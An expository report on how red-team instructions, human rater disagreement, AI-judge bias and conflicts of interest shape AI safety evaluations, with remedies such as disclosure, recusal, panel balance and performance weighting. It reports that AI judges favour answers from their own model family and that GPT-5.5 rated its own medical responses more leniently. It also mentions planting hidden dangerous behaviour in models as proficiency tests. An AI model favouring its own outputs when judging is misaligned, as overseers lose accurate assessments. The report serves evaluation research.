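Instructions can change what a team finds even if its members stay the same. Feffer and colleagues tested this with an AI model as the attacker because a model, unlike a person, can start afresh with each set of instructions. They adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and made 22,500 attempts against five target models. Success rates varied significantly with the wording. Versions that defined the harm explicitly produced fewer successes than versions that didn't. One speculative explanation is that a definition discourages the attacker from looking beyond it. With only five original texts, however, it is hard to separate the effect of a definition from the effects of the rest of the text.

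Testing whether nurses find more problems than engineers requires giving both groups the same instructions. Readers of published results often can't check whether this was done, because some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

### Human raters who disagree about safety

A red team's reports also need checking, because a member who reported every answer as dangerous would never miss a fault. People disagree about which reports are right.

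Google researchers built an early dataset to study such disagreement. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans to rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the answers of 104 after removing careless raters. Most datasets of this kind have three to five raters per conversation. The researchers balanced the ages and ethnic groups of the people they recruited so they could compare groups directly. Which group's members agreed most with one another depended on the measure. Latino raters did on a standard measure of reliability, and white raters did when the researchers counted how many had chosen the most popular answer.

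A small panel drawn from one group can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose that 60% of one group and 20% of another would call a conversation unsafe. Three raters from the first group will call it unsafe by majority vote 65% of the time, and three from the second group only 10% of the time. A developer who sees only the final label cannot tell that the other group would probably have reversed it.

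In the STAR study, Weidinger and colleagues tried to choose raters who knew the subject. Medical professionals rated conversations about medicine, fact-checkers rated those about public affairs, and members of a demographic group usually rated attacks on that group. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers concluded that matching raters to the group under attack made the ratings more sensitive to harm. More sensitive ratings aren't always more accurate, but members of a group are well placed to judge whether a remark demeans it.

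*Just a strange pic* (2025) separated how harmful raters found an AI-generated image from how harmful they thought others would find it. The gap between the two differed from group to group. In some cases, groups that were generally more sensitive to harm gave lower ratings than their peers, so an organiser can't assume that adding such a group will raise every score. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) divided raters more finely, into 30 groups that each combined several traits, such as Asian women of Generation X.

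*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to infer the rules that raters follow. Rules distinctive of one demographic group applied mostly to items that group rated differently from other groups. Where the groups agreed, their different rules were often just different ways of reaching the same verdict. The researchers don't claim that identity causes the differences, and they warn against using a group's pattern to predict what any one member will value.

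People with the same training can disagree just as much. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted half of the last message in a set of medical conversations and tested whether AI models detected that something was missing. Two independent clinicians, neither with financial ties to the models' developers, rated the same 50 responses without knowing which model had written them. One considered 52% of the responses appropriately cautious and the other 70%, so a study that had recruited only the second clinician would have made the models look much safer. The two clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 responses.

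Detailed criteria reduce disagreement but do not eliminate it. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gave human annotators written definitions and asked them to judge the behaviour of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Three annotators all agreed on 70 of 84 actions when choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", but on only 41 of 82 items when rating the agent's awareness of a risk on a four-level scale.

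Disagreement among people also makes it hard to say how good an AI judge is. Whether Grok 4.3 is too lenient, for example, depends on which clinician sets the standard. It approved 66% of the medical responses, 14 percentage points more than the stricter clinician and four points fewer than the more lenient one.

### Replacing one AI judge

Researchers can replace one member of a panel of AI judges and keep the questions, the answers and the other judges exactly as they were, which is impossible with a human panel.

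Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether AI judges favour related models. They took one judge and one candidate from each of four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no judge rated its own answers. Every judge compared every pair of candidates in both orders for each of 194 prompts, which gave 9,312 judgements.

Measuring favouritism is harder than it looks. The obvious method is to ask whether the Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to those of other families. It does, by 16 percentage points, but Qwen was also the strongest candidate, so its judge may simply have recognised better answers. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much support one candidate received from different judges. If $P(j,c)$ is the average support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$, the favouritism within family $f$ is

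$$P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)$$

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Favouritism | Result of the obvious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The last two columns are in percentage points, and small discrepancies come from rounding. All four families show some favouritism when different judges' ratings of the same candidate are compared, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for human opinions of the answers' quality. Yi's judge supported Yi's answers about as much as it supported the others, which looks impartial until its ratings are compared with those of the other judges, who rated Yi's answers clearly worse.

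When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, the outcome differed from that of a balanced four-family panel in 18.5% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 16.4–20.8).

Some of that may not be favouritism, because the judges were also inconsistent. In 55.4% of pairs, a judge picked a different winner when the order of the answers was reversed. A judge that picks one answer with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, will change its choice with probability $2p(1-p)$, which can't exceed 50%. The Gemma judge changed its choice on 79% of pairs, which suggests that it mostly chose whichever answer came first. Adding or removing a judge like that can change a verdict even if no judge favours its own model family. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, so some of the 18.5% is probably ordinary disagreement.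 The models are fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Afrasyab's medical study used newer models. GPT-5.5 first judged every model's responses, including its own, and then models from all four providers judged the same responses. The table shows how often each model answered confidently when it should have detected that information was missing.

| Model | GPT-5.5 as the only judge | Three judges from other providers |
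|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 fell from second place to third when it no longer judged itself. The right-hand column isn't a perfectly fair ranking, because a different trio judged each model and some judges are stricter than others. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, which partly explains why it rated itself favorably. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab estimated its self-preference at about ten percentage points, but with 50 conversations that could be chance. The evidence of self-preference was slightly stronger for the four providers together (p = 0.04).

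The four-judge panel ranked GPT-5.5 third, and dropping any one judge, including GPT-5.5 itself, left the models in the same order. The misleading result came from using a model as the sole judge of its own work.

Using more judges didn't ensure agreement with doctors, though. All four AI judges approved 31 of the responses that the clinicians also rated, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those. This would be expected if AI judges share blind spots, as in the panel of nine models whose votes were worth about two independent ones.

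### Two studies that found little favouritism

Shang and colleagues used a panel of three AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to judge whether AI agents had acted safely. Four of the models they tested came from these companies. For each of the four, they replaced the judge from the same company with a DeepSeek model and had the new panel judge 250 responses again. The share of responses judged safe fell by 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

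However, a majority vote can hide one judge's favouritism, because a related judge can change the verdict only when the other two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of responses, and the related judge is ten percentage points more likely than its replacement to call those responses safe. The panel's safe rate then rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points, as much as the largest change Shang and colleagues saw. Their result is good evidence that the panel's overall scores were sound, but weaker evidence that each judge was impartial.

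Zubeldia and colleagues looked at individual votes, which avoids this problem. Their three judges, again from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decided whether each AI reviewer had caught each planted error. On average, a judge credited reviewers built on its own company's models with slightly fewer catches than the other two judges did, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. The difference was 1.4 percentage points for the astrophysics papers and 0.2 for a set of machine-learning papers, where the true difference could easily be zero.

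The most likely reason for the contrast is that some judges had to decide more for themselves than others. Zubeldia's judges had a description of every planted error and only had to check whether the review mentioned it. Shang's judges had a written explanation of the risk in each scenario when they judged safety. Awuni's judges had to choose the better of two open-ended answers, which depends much more on taste.

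The judges' agreement with one another supports this. When Zubeldia's judges had a known error to look for, their votes correlated at about 0.9. When a similar panel had no answer key and had to decide whether a reviewer's general criticism of an unaltered paper was justified, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test for favouritism in that harder task, so the evidence is indirect.

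The judges may prefer familiar writing when they have a choice. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, word by word. Text from the judge's own family was roughly twice as predictable as text from other families. After they controlled for this, the statistical link between family and support shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, since clear writing might be both easier to predict and better. But an effect of familiarity would explain why the preference disappears when judges check for a specific error, because style then matters very little.

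Model age can't be the whole explanation, since Afrasyab found signs of favouritism in recent models. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. A direct test would have the same judges rate the same answers twice, once with a reference answer and once without.

### Why people are a different case

These results don't show how much a company's employees favour its products. An AI judge from the same family as a candidate has no salary, shares or career to protect. If it favours writing that resembles its own, its bias is most like a scholar's preference for work in their own tradition, which is closer to an intellectual commitment than to a financial interest. Employees also know they have a tie to the company. Some may favour their employer without noticing, while others may judge it more harshly in order to look fair.

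The experiment also cannot be repeated exactly with people. Replacing a company engineer with a professor changes the person's knowledge, temperament and experience of the product as well as the employer, which is why affiliation bias is so hard to isolate in human panels. Neither the 18.5% nor the favouritism scores can be used as estimates for people.

The method of comparison still applies. If Anthropic's staff rate Claude above rival models, they may be right. A more informative test is whether they rate Claude higher than other companies' staff do when the models' names are hidden. Even that test is imperfect, because people who use a model every day may recognise its style.

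## What disclosure, recusal, balance and weighting can do

The organiser of a human panel can respond to conflicts of interest and lopsided membership in four main ways: publish members' interests, remove some members, choose members whose leanings offset one another, or weight some answers more than others. These remedies address different problems, so a panel that applies one carefully can still go wrong because of a problem that remedy doesn't address.

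### Disclosure

Disclosure lets readers correct for a possible bias. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, a group of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to state their relationship with the developer so that readers can consider possible biases and decide whether they need further independent testing. Disclosure takes little effort, and the panel keeps all its experts. But it works only if readers know how much to discount what they read, and if experts behave no worse after disclosing.

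Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from another student who had a much better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Half of the second group had their incentive disclosed to the estimator. The table rounds the averages to the nearest dollar.

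| Advisers' incentive | Advice | Estimate | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16 | $14 | $2 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Estimators became more suspicious after disclosure, but not enough to offset the inflated advice. Advisers who disclosed a conflict inflated their advice by about $8 compared with advisers who had none, and estimators took off only about $4 more. Estimators who were told of the conflict made worse estimates and earned less money than those who were not. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect a discount, or because they feel less obliged to be honest with someone who has been warned.

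Later experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on the setting. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. The coin-jar advisers had no such choice, but an expert invited onto an AI panel can often sell some shares or decline a consulting fee. Organisers who want this benefit should announce the disclosure rule with the invitation, because the first meeting is too late.

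Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser admitted a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people decided in private. This is a good reason to have an official read out members' interests, as the FDA does, and to collect ratings privately afterwards.

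None of these experiments used specialists with public reputations, and people who read a report have never met its authors. But the experiments do show that disclosure doesn't reliably cancel a bias. Readers of AI ratings have an even harder task than the people estimating the coins, who at least knew which way their advisers wanted to push their estimates.

### Two conflict statements from 2026

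Two AI papers published in 2026 deal openly with conflicts of interest, but in nearly opposite ways. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked the work most needed to secure AI systems, using interviews with leaders in the field and an expert workshop. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of the three hold equity in it. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

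Their disclosure statement is unusually specific. It lists the recommendations that could expand each company's market, and adds that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A reader can therefore compare the declared interests with the results. Five of the ten areas ranked most important appear on those lists:

- permission frameworks for AI agents (third)
- public-private partnerships on AI security (sixth)
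- auditing protocols (seventh)
- formal verification, or mathematical proof, of security properties (ninth)
- risk management for AI agents (tenth)

The overlap doesn't prove bias. People found companies to meet needs they consider important, so we should expect other experts to agree with them sometimes. The statement lets a concerned reader ask for better evidence on those five and worry less about the rest, which a list of employers alone wouldn't allow. But it doesn't cover another author's job at Palo Alto Networks, a large seller of security products.

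RAND, which employs several of the other authors, also had the paper reviewed by people with no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. The reviewers received the full disclosure statement before they began, and RAND asked them whether the methods could systematically favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

Gekker and colleagues justify this by saying research shows that reviewers scrutinise a paper more sharply when they know its authors' conflicts. But in the most direct trial, *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), an emergency medicine journal sent authors' declarations to a random half of its reviewers. Across nearly 1,500 manuscripts, the declarations made no detectable difference to reviewers' ratings, even when the authors had conflicts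 to declare.

Readers do sometimes react to funding. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied the stated funder. They trusted the industry-funded trials less, even when the trials were rigorous, so disclosure can also make readers discount good work. RAND's pointed questions may well do more than a declaration alone, because they tell reviewers what to look for, but nobody seems to have tested this.

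Saeri and colleagues instead had their Delphi panel answer anonymously and reported only combined results, which they say limits the influence of individual interests. The five core researchers declare no competing interests, but acknowledge that some of the panellists who became co-authors may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI.

Averaging limits the effect of one biased rater. Dangerous capabilities had 120 raters, so a member whose answer was 60 percentage points too high would raise the mean by only half a point. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that members share. If half the raters were off by ten points in the same direction, the mean would move by five points, however many raters there were.

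Anonymity has a similar limit. It protects members who privately disagree with their employers, because managers can't trace their answers. But it doesn't change answers that members sincerely believe, and it also protects anyone who deliberately slants an answer. Readers of the Delphi study have to trust that the interests on the panel roughly cancel out, whereas the agenda lets readers see who might gain from which recommendation.

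Aggregation also can't correct a bias in the questions, since everyone answers the same ones. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that the bank didn't influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. A bank that buys AI systems has some interest in who is held responsible when they fail, and the panel assigned the most responsibility to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Many people with no connection to a bank would say the same, so the result is little evidence of influence. The relevant safeguard is that the design is published, so readers can inspect it for bias.

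### Recusal

With recusal, nobody has to guess how large a discount to apply. In AI evaluation, the main rules come from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators. Its 2025 standard, *AEF-1*, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, describes how it applies them:

- It asks for enough access to the model, including versions without safety filters, and says publicly if the access was insufficient.
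- It never accepts payment that depends on the results, and it discloses whether it received any funding.
- It controls the methods, the analysis and the text of its public reports.
- It publishes enough detail for readers to interpret the results.
- It withholds dangerous or confidential information, but developers can't use redactions to hide bad results.

*AEF-1* also has a recusal rule. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, people shouldn't evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in it. Direct equity is a sensible criterion because shares can be very valuable and their ownership is fairly easy to check.

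The rule leaves out several kinds of people with similar incentives. An evaluator of OpenAI's models who owns Microsoft shares has no direct equity in OpenAI, but Microsoft owns about a quarter of it. An evaluator with Anthropic shares might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* mentions assessors whose bonuses depend on an AI company's financial performance, which gives them much the same stake as shareholders. The rule also misses people who hope to work for the company, and former employees who have sold their shares but still have close friends there.

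Some evaluators go further than the equity rule. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) recuses anyone considered to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. That wording could cover the bonus and perhaps the Microsoft shares, but someone must decide what counts as an interest.

Recusing individuals also can't fix a conflicted arrangement between an evaluator and a company. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market rate, though it refuses grants and investments from them outside those contracts. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Changing such arrangements would require something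 like the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

Extending recusal to every tie would leave fewer people available to evaluate AI systems. Charnock and colleagues warn that cooling-off periods, which temporarily bar people from evaluating a former employer, restrict careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit. They consider a blanket ban on anyone with past connections to a frontier developer impractical and undesirable. The FDA grants conflict-of-interest waivers because drug regulators faced the same shortage.

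Charnock and colleagues note that US financial audit firms must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence, before they accept a client and every year afterwards. As a compromise, AI evaluators could combine a similarly broad disclosure rule with a narrow recusal rule. They could also limit a conflicted expert's role instead of excluding the expert altogether. For example, a recent employee could explain how a company's monitoring system works, answer questions, and leave before the others rate it. The explanation might still influence the rating, but the panel would at least know who gave it.

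Recusal can also create a composition effect. Suppose five company employees each put a risk at 5% and five safety researchers each put it at 20%, for a panel mean of 12.5%. If the employees have to leave because they own shares in the company, the mean rises to 20% even though nobody has changed their mind. Whether the panel becomes more accurate depends on whether the employees' low estimates came from their financial interest or from their knowledge of the system.

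### Three official panels

Governments have mostly tried to make expert bodies credible by balancing their membership. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that advises on enforcement and can alert authorities to dangerous general-purpose models. The International AI Safety Report has a looser structure, with a writing team and a separate advisory panel.

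| Body | Who chooses | What the rules balance | Protection against conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | Region, gender and discipline, with at most two members of one nationality or affiliation | Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts; UN employees can't join |
| EU panel | The European Commission selects up to 60 people | Gender and geography | Members must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests |
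| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads the writers; governments and international bodies nominate the advisers | Countries, through the nominations | The writers have the final say over the content |

The UN allows at most two members per affiliation, so no company can fill more than 5% of the seats, but several companies could have two members each. The EU excludes people who depend on any provider, not just the one whose model is under discussion. That would rule out an Anthropic shareholder, whom the equity rule in *AEF-1* allows to judge OpenAI. The safety report's main protection is against governments, which can nominate advisers but can't dictate the text.

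In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the UN panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States objected that the UN was exceeding its role, so a different list of members would probably not have satisfied it. Balanced membership can reassure people who accept that a panel should exist and doubt only whether it will be fair.

### Which line to balance along

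Judging by the surveys of AI researchers, balancing a panel by region would probably change its risk estimates somewhat, and balancing it by sector would change them very little. The largest gaps in estimates are between AI safety researchers and everyone else. None of the criteria in the table concerns what members think about AI's dangers, so all three bodies could follow their rules and still draw most of their members from one side of the debate over those dangers.

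Balancing a panel by country is still worthwhile because it improves coverage and legitimacy, though it doesn't make the panel's estimate of catastrophic risk more accurate. A panel of North Americans may not know how a chatbot performs in Swahili or what happens when a small state's tax office depends on a foreign model. Governments are also more likely to act on advice from a body that includes their own scientists.

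Balancing a panel by opinion is difficult because the organiser has to decide how many seats each camp should get. An equal split could make a minority view look like half of expert opinion, while a proportional split requires a reliable count of how many experts hold each view. Survey nonresponse makes such counts uncertain. Experts who haven't taken a public position would also be hard to assign to a camp, although they may be the most open to evidence.

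Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that independence of mind matters more than numerical balance. The company recruits experts to judge how AI models handle politics and breaking news. It wants a diverse group, but warns that pursuing "a perfectly balanced nose count" can undermine the search for people who reason dispassionately and can state the other side's case fairly. Ten partisans from each camp might vote for their own side, and their average would then mostly reflect how the panel was composed.

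Such people are hard to recognise. An organiser is likely to find experts reasonable when they share the organiser's conclusions, whereas anyone can check which camps a panel includes. Forum AI relies partly on reputation. It names all its experts and expects them to resist pressure because they have spent decades building their standing. But a public reputation can tie an expert to a view, so it can be an intellectual commitment as well as a safeguard. The company also sells access to these experts, which gives it a reason to think highly of them.

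A more objective test would ask each candidate to write the best case for the view they reject, and have people who hold that view grade it without knowing who wrote it. The organiser could then choose high scorers from several camps. The panel would be less exactly balanced between camps, but its members could at least understand an argument that ought to change their minds.

### Weighting by performance

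An organiser can decide how much each answer counts instead of choosing who sits on the panel. The best-known method, usually called the classical model, was developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. It gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which the organiser knows the answers to and the experts don't.

1. For each seed question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle value and a 95% chance that it lies below the high value.
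2. These values create four intervals. Over many questions, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares $p_i$ and the observed shares $s_i$.
3. The organiser measures the mismatch between them over $N$ questions and calculates how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance:

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}, \qquad C = P(\chi^2_3 > 2N I)$$

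4. $C$ is the calibration score. The organiser multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

The method penalizes overconfidence heavily. The table compares two experts on ten seed questions, on the assumption that the second expert's narrow ranges earn twice the first expert's information score.

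| | Truth in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Overconfident expert | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.4% |

The overconfident expert gave ranges that should have missed the truth once in ten questions but missed it six times. Doubling the information score barely offsets those misses.

In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies that had used the classical model. They could not check most of the final forecasts, so they weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the seed questions and tested the weighted panel on the rest. The weighted panel beat equal weighting in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. Cooke had an intellectual commitment to the result. An earlier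 analysis of fewer studies by Robert Clemen (2008) found no clear advantage on held-out questions.

Even in the favourable analysis, the gain came from narrower ranges. The weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated on the held-back questions. A dam engineer may gladly accept that trade-off, but a regulator worried about catastrophe might prefer wider ranges that are a little more likely to contain the truth.

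Luck also affects the weights. $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, so such experts will get scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. One might score 0.9 and another 0.1, and the first would get nine times the weight despite being no better. More seed questions make it easier to catch badly calibrated experts, but they don't remove these random differences among well-calibrated ones.

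### Finding questions with known answers

Seed questions should resemble the questions the panel cares about. That is manageable for volcanoes or bridges, which have long records, but AI catastrophes have no such record. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk.

Organisers could bring seed questions closer to the risk being rated by splitting it into steps and writing questions about the steps that people can measure. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, they might use the unpublished results of a trial that measured how much a model helped novices break into a test network. They might also ask how many of a set of known flaws a company's filters would catch. No seed question could cover the last steps, such as how a government would respond to a large attack, and those steps may account for most of the disagreement.

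Company staff may already know the answers to the seed questions, or know enough to guess them. The method would then give more weight to the members with the largest financial conflicts. That extra weight isn't simply an error, because their knowledge is real. But an expert who answers the seed questions honestly because the organiser will score them can still slant an answer about catastrophe that nobody will ever score. Testing calibration on neutral questions can't detect a bias that appears only when the expert's interests are at stake.

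Some seed questions should therefore involve those interests. An organiser could ask employees of several companies how often each company's model failed a safety test whose results were still secret. If every group underestimated failures by its own employer's model, the organiser would have direct evidence of affiliation bias and a rough measure of its size.

It is easier to create test cases with known answers for evaluators than for forecasters. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those used in forensic laboratories, with some test cases hidden among ordinary work. For instance, an oversight body could build a hidden dangerous behaviour into a model and send it for evaluation as if it were a real product. Missing the behaviour would show a lack of skill, while finding it but describing it too gently would show a different problem that a written exam is unlikely to expose.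 Such models would be expensive to build, and the developer would have to help keep the test secret.

### Reporting results by subgroup

Readers who disagree about how to weight a panel's groups can still use its answers if the organiser publishes each group's results separately, for example when a panel of thirty estimates the chance of an AI accident.

| Group | Members | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
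| Company staff | 6 | 8% |
| Academics | 14 | 12% |
| Safety researchers | 10 | 25% |

The overall mean is 15.5%. A reader who distrusts the company staff can leave them out and get 17.4%, and one who distrusts the safety researchers can leave them out and get 10.8%. Weighting the three groups equally gives 15%. No set of weights on the groups can produce a mean below 8% or above 25%, so if a policy makes sense at both 8% and 25%, the choice of weights doesn't matter for that decision. If the policy makes sense only above 15%, readers can see that the decision depends on the panel's composition.

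Subgroup results are noisy when the groups are small. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, individual estimates of the risk from dangerous capabilities had a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points. If all nine panellists from frontier companies had rated it, the margin of error on their mean would have been about 20 points. An organiser who expects to report a group separately therefore has to recruit enough of its members from the start, even if that makes the group a larger share of the panel than of the field.

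The choice of groups can also mislead. Dividing a panel into industry and academia might show nearly equal means and hide a large gap, within both groups, between safety researchers and everyone else. An organiser who tries many divisions will find a few large gaps by chance, and could publish whichever suits an argument. Announcing the groups before collecting the answers would prevent most of this selective reporting. Publishing anonymous individual answers with several traits of each respondent would let readers try other divisions, but every added trait makes it easier to work out who gave which answer.
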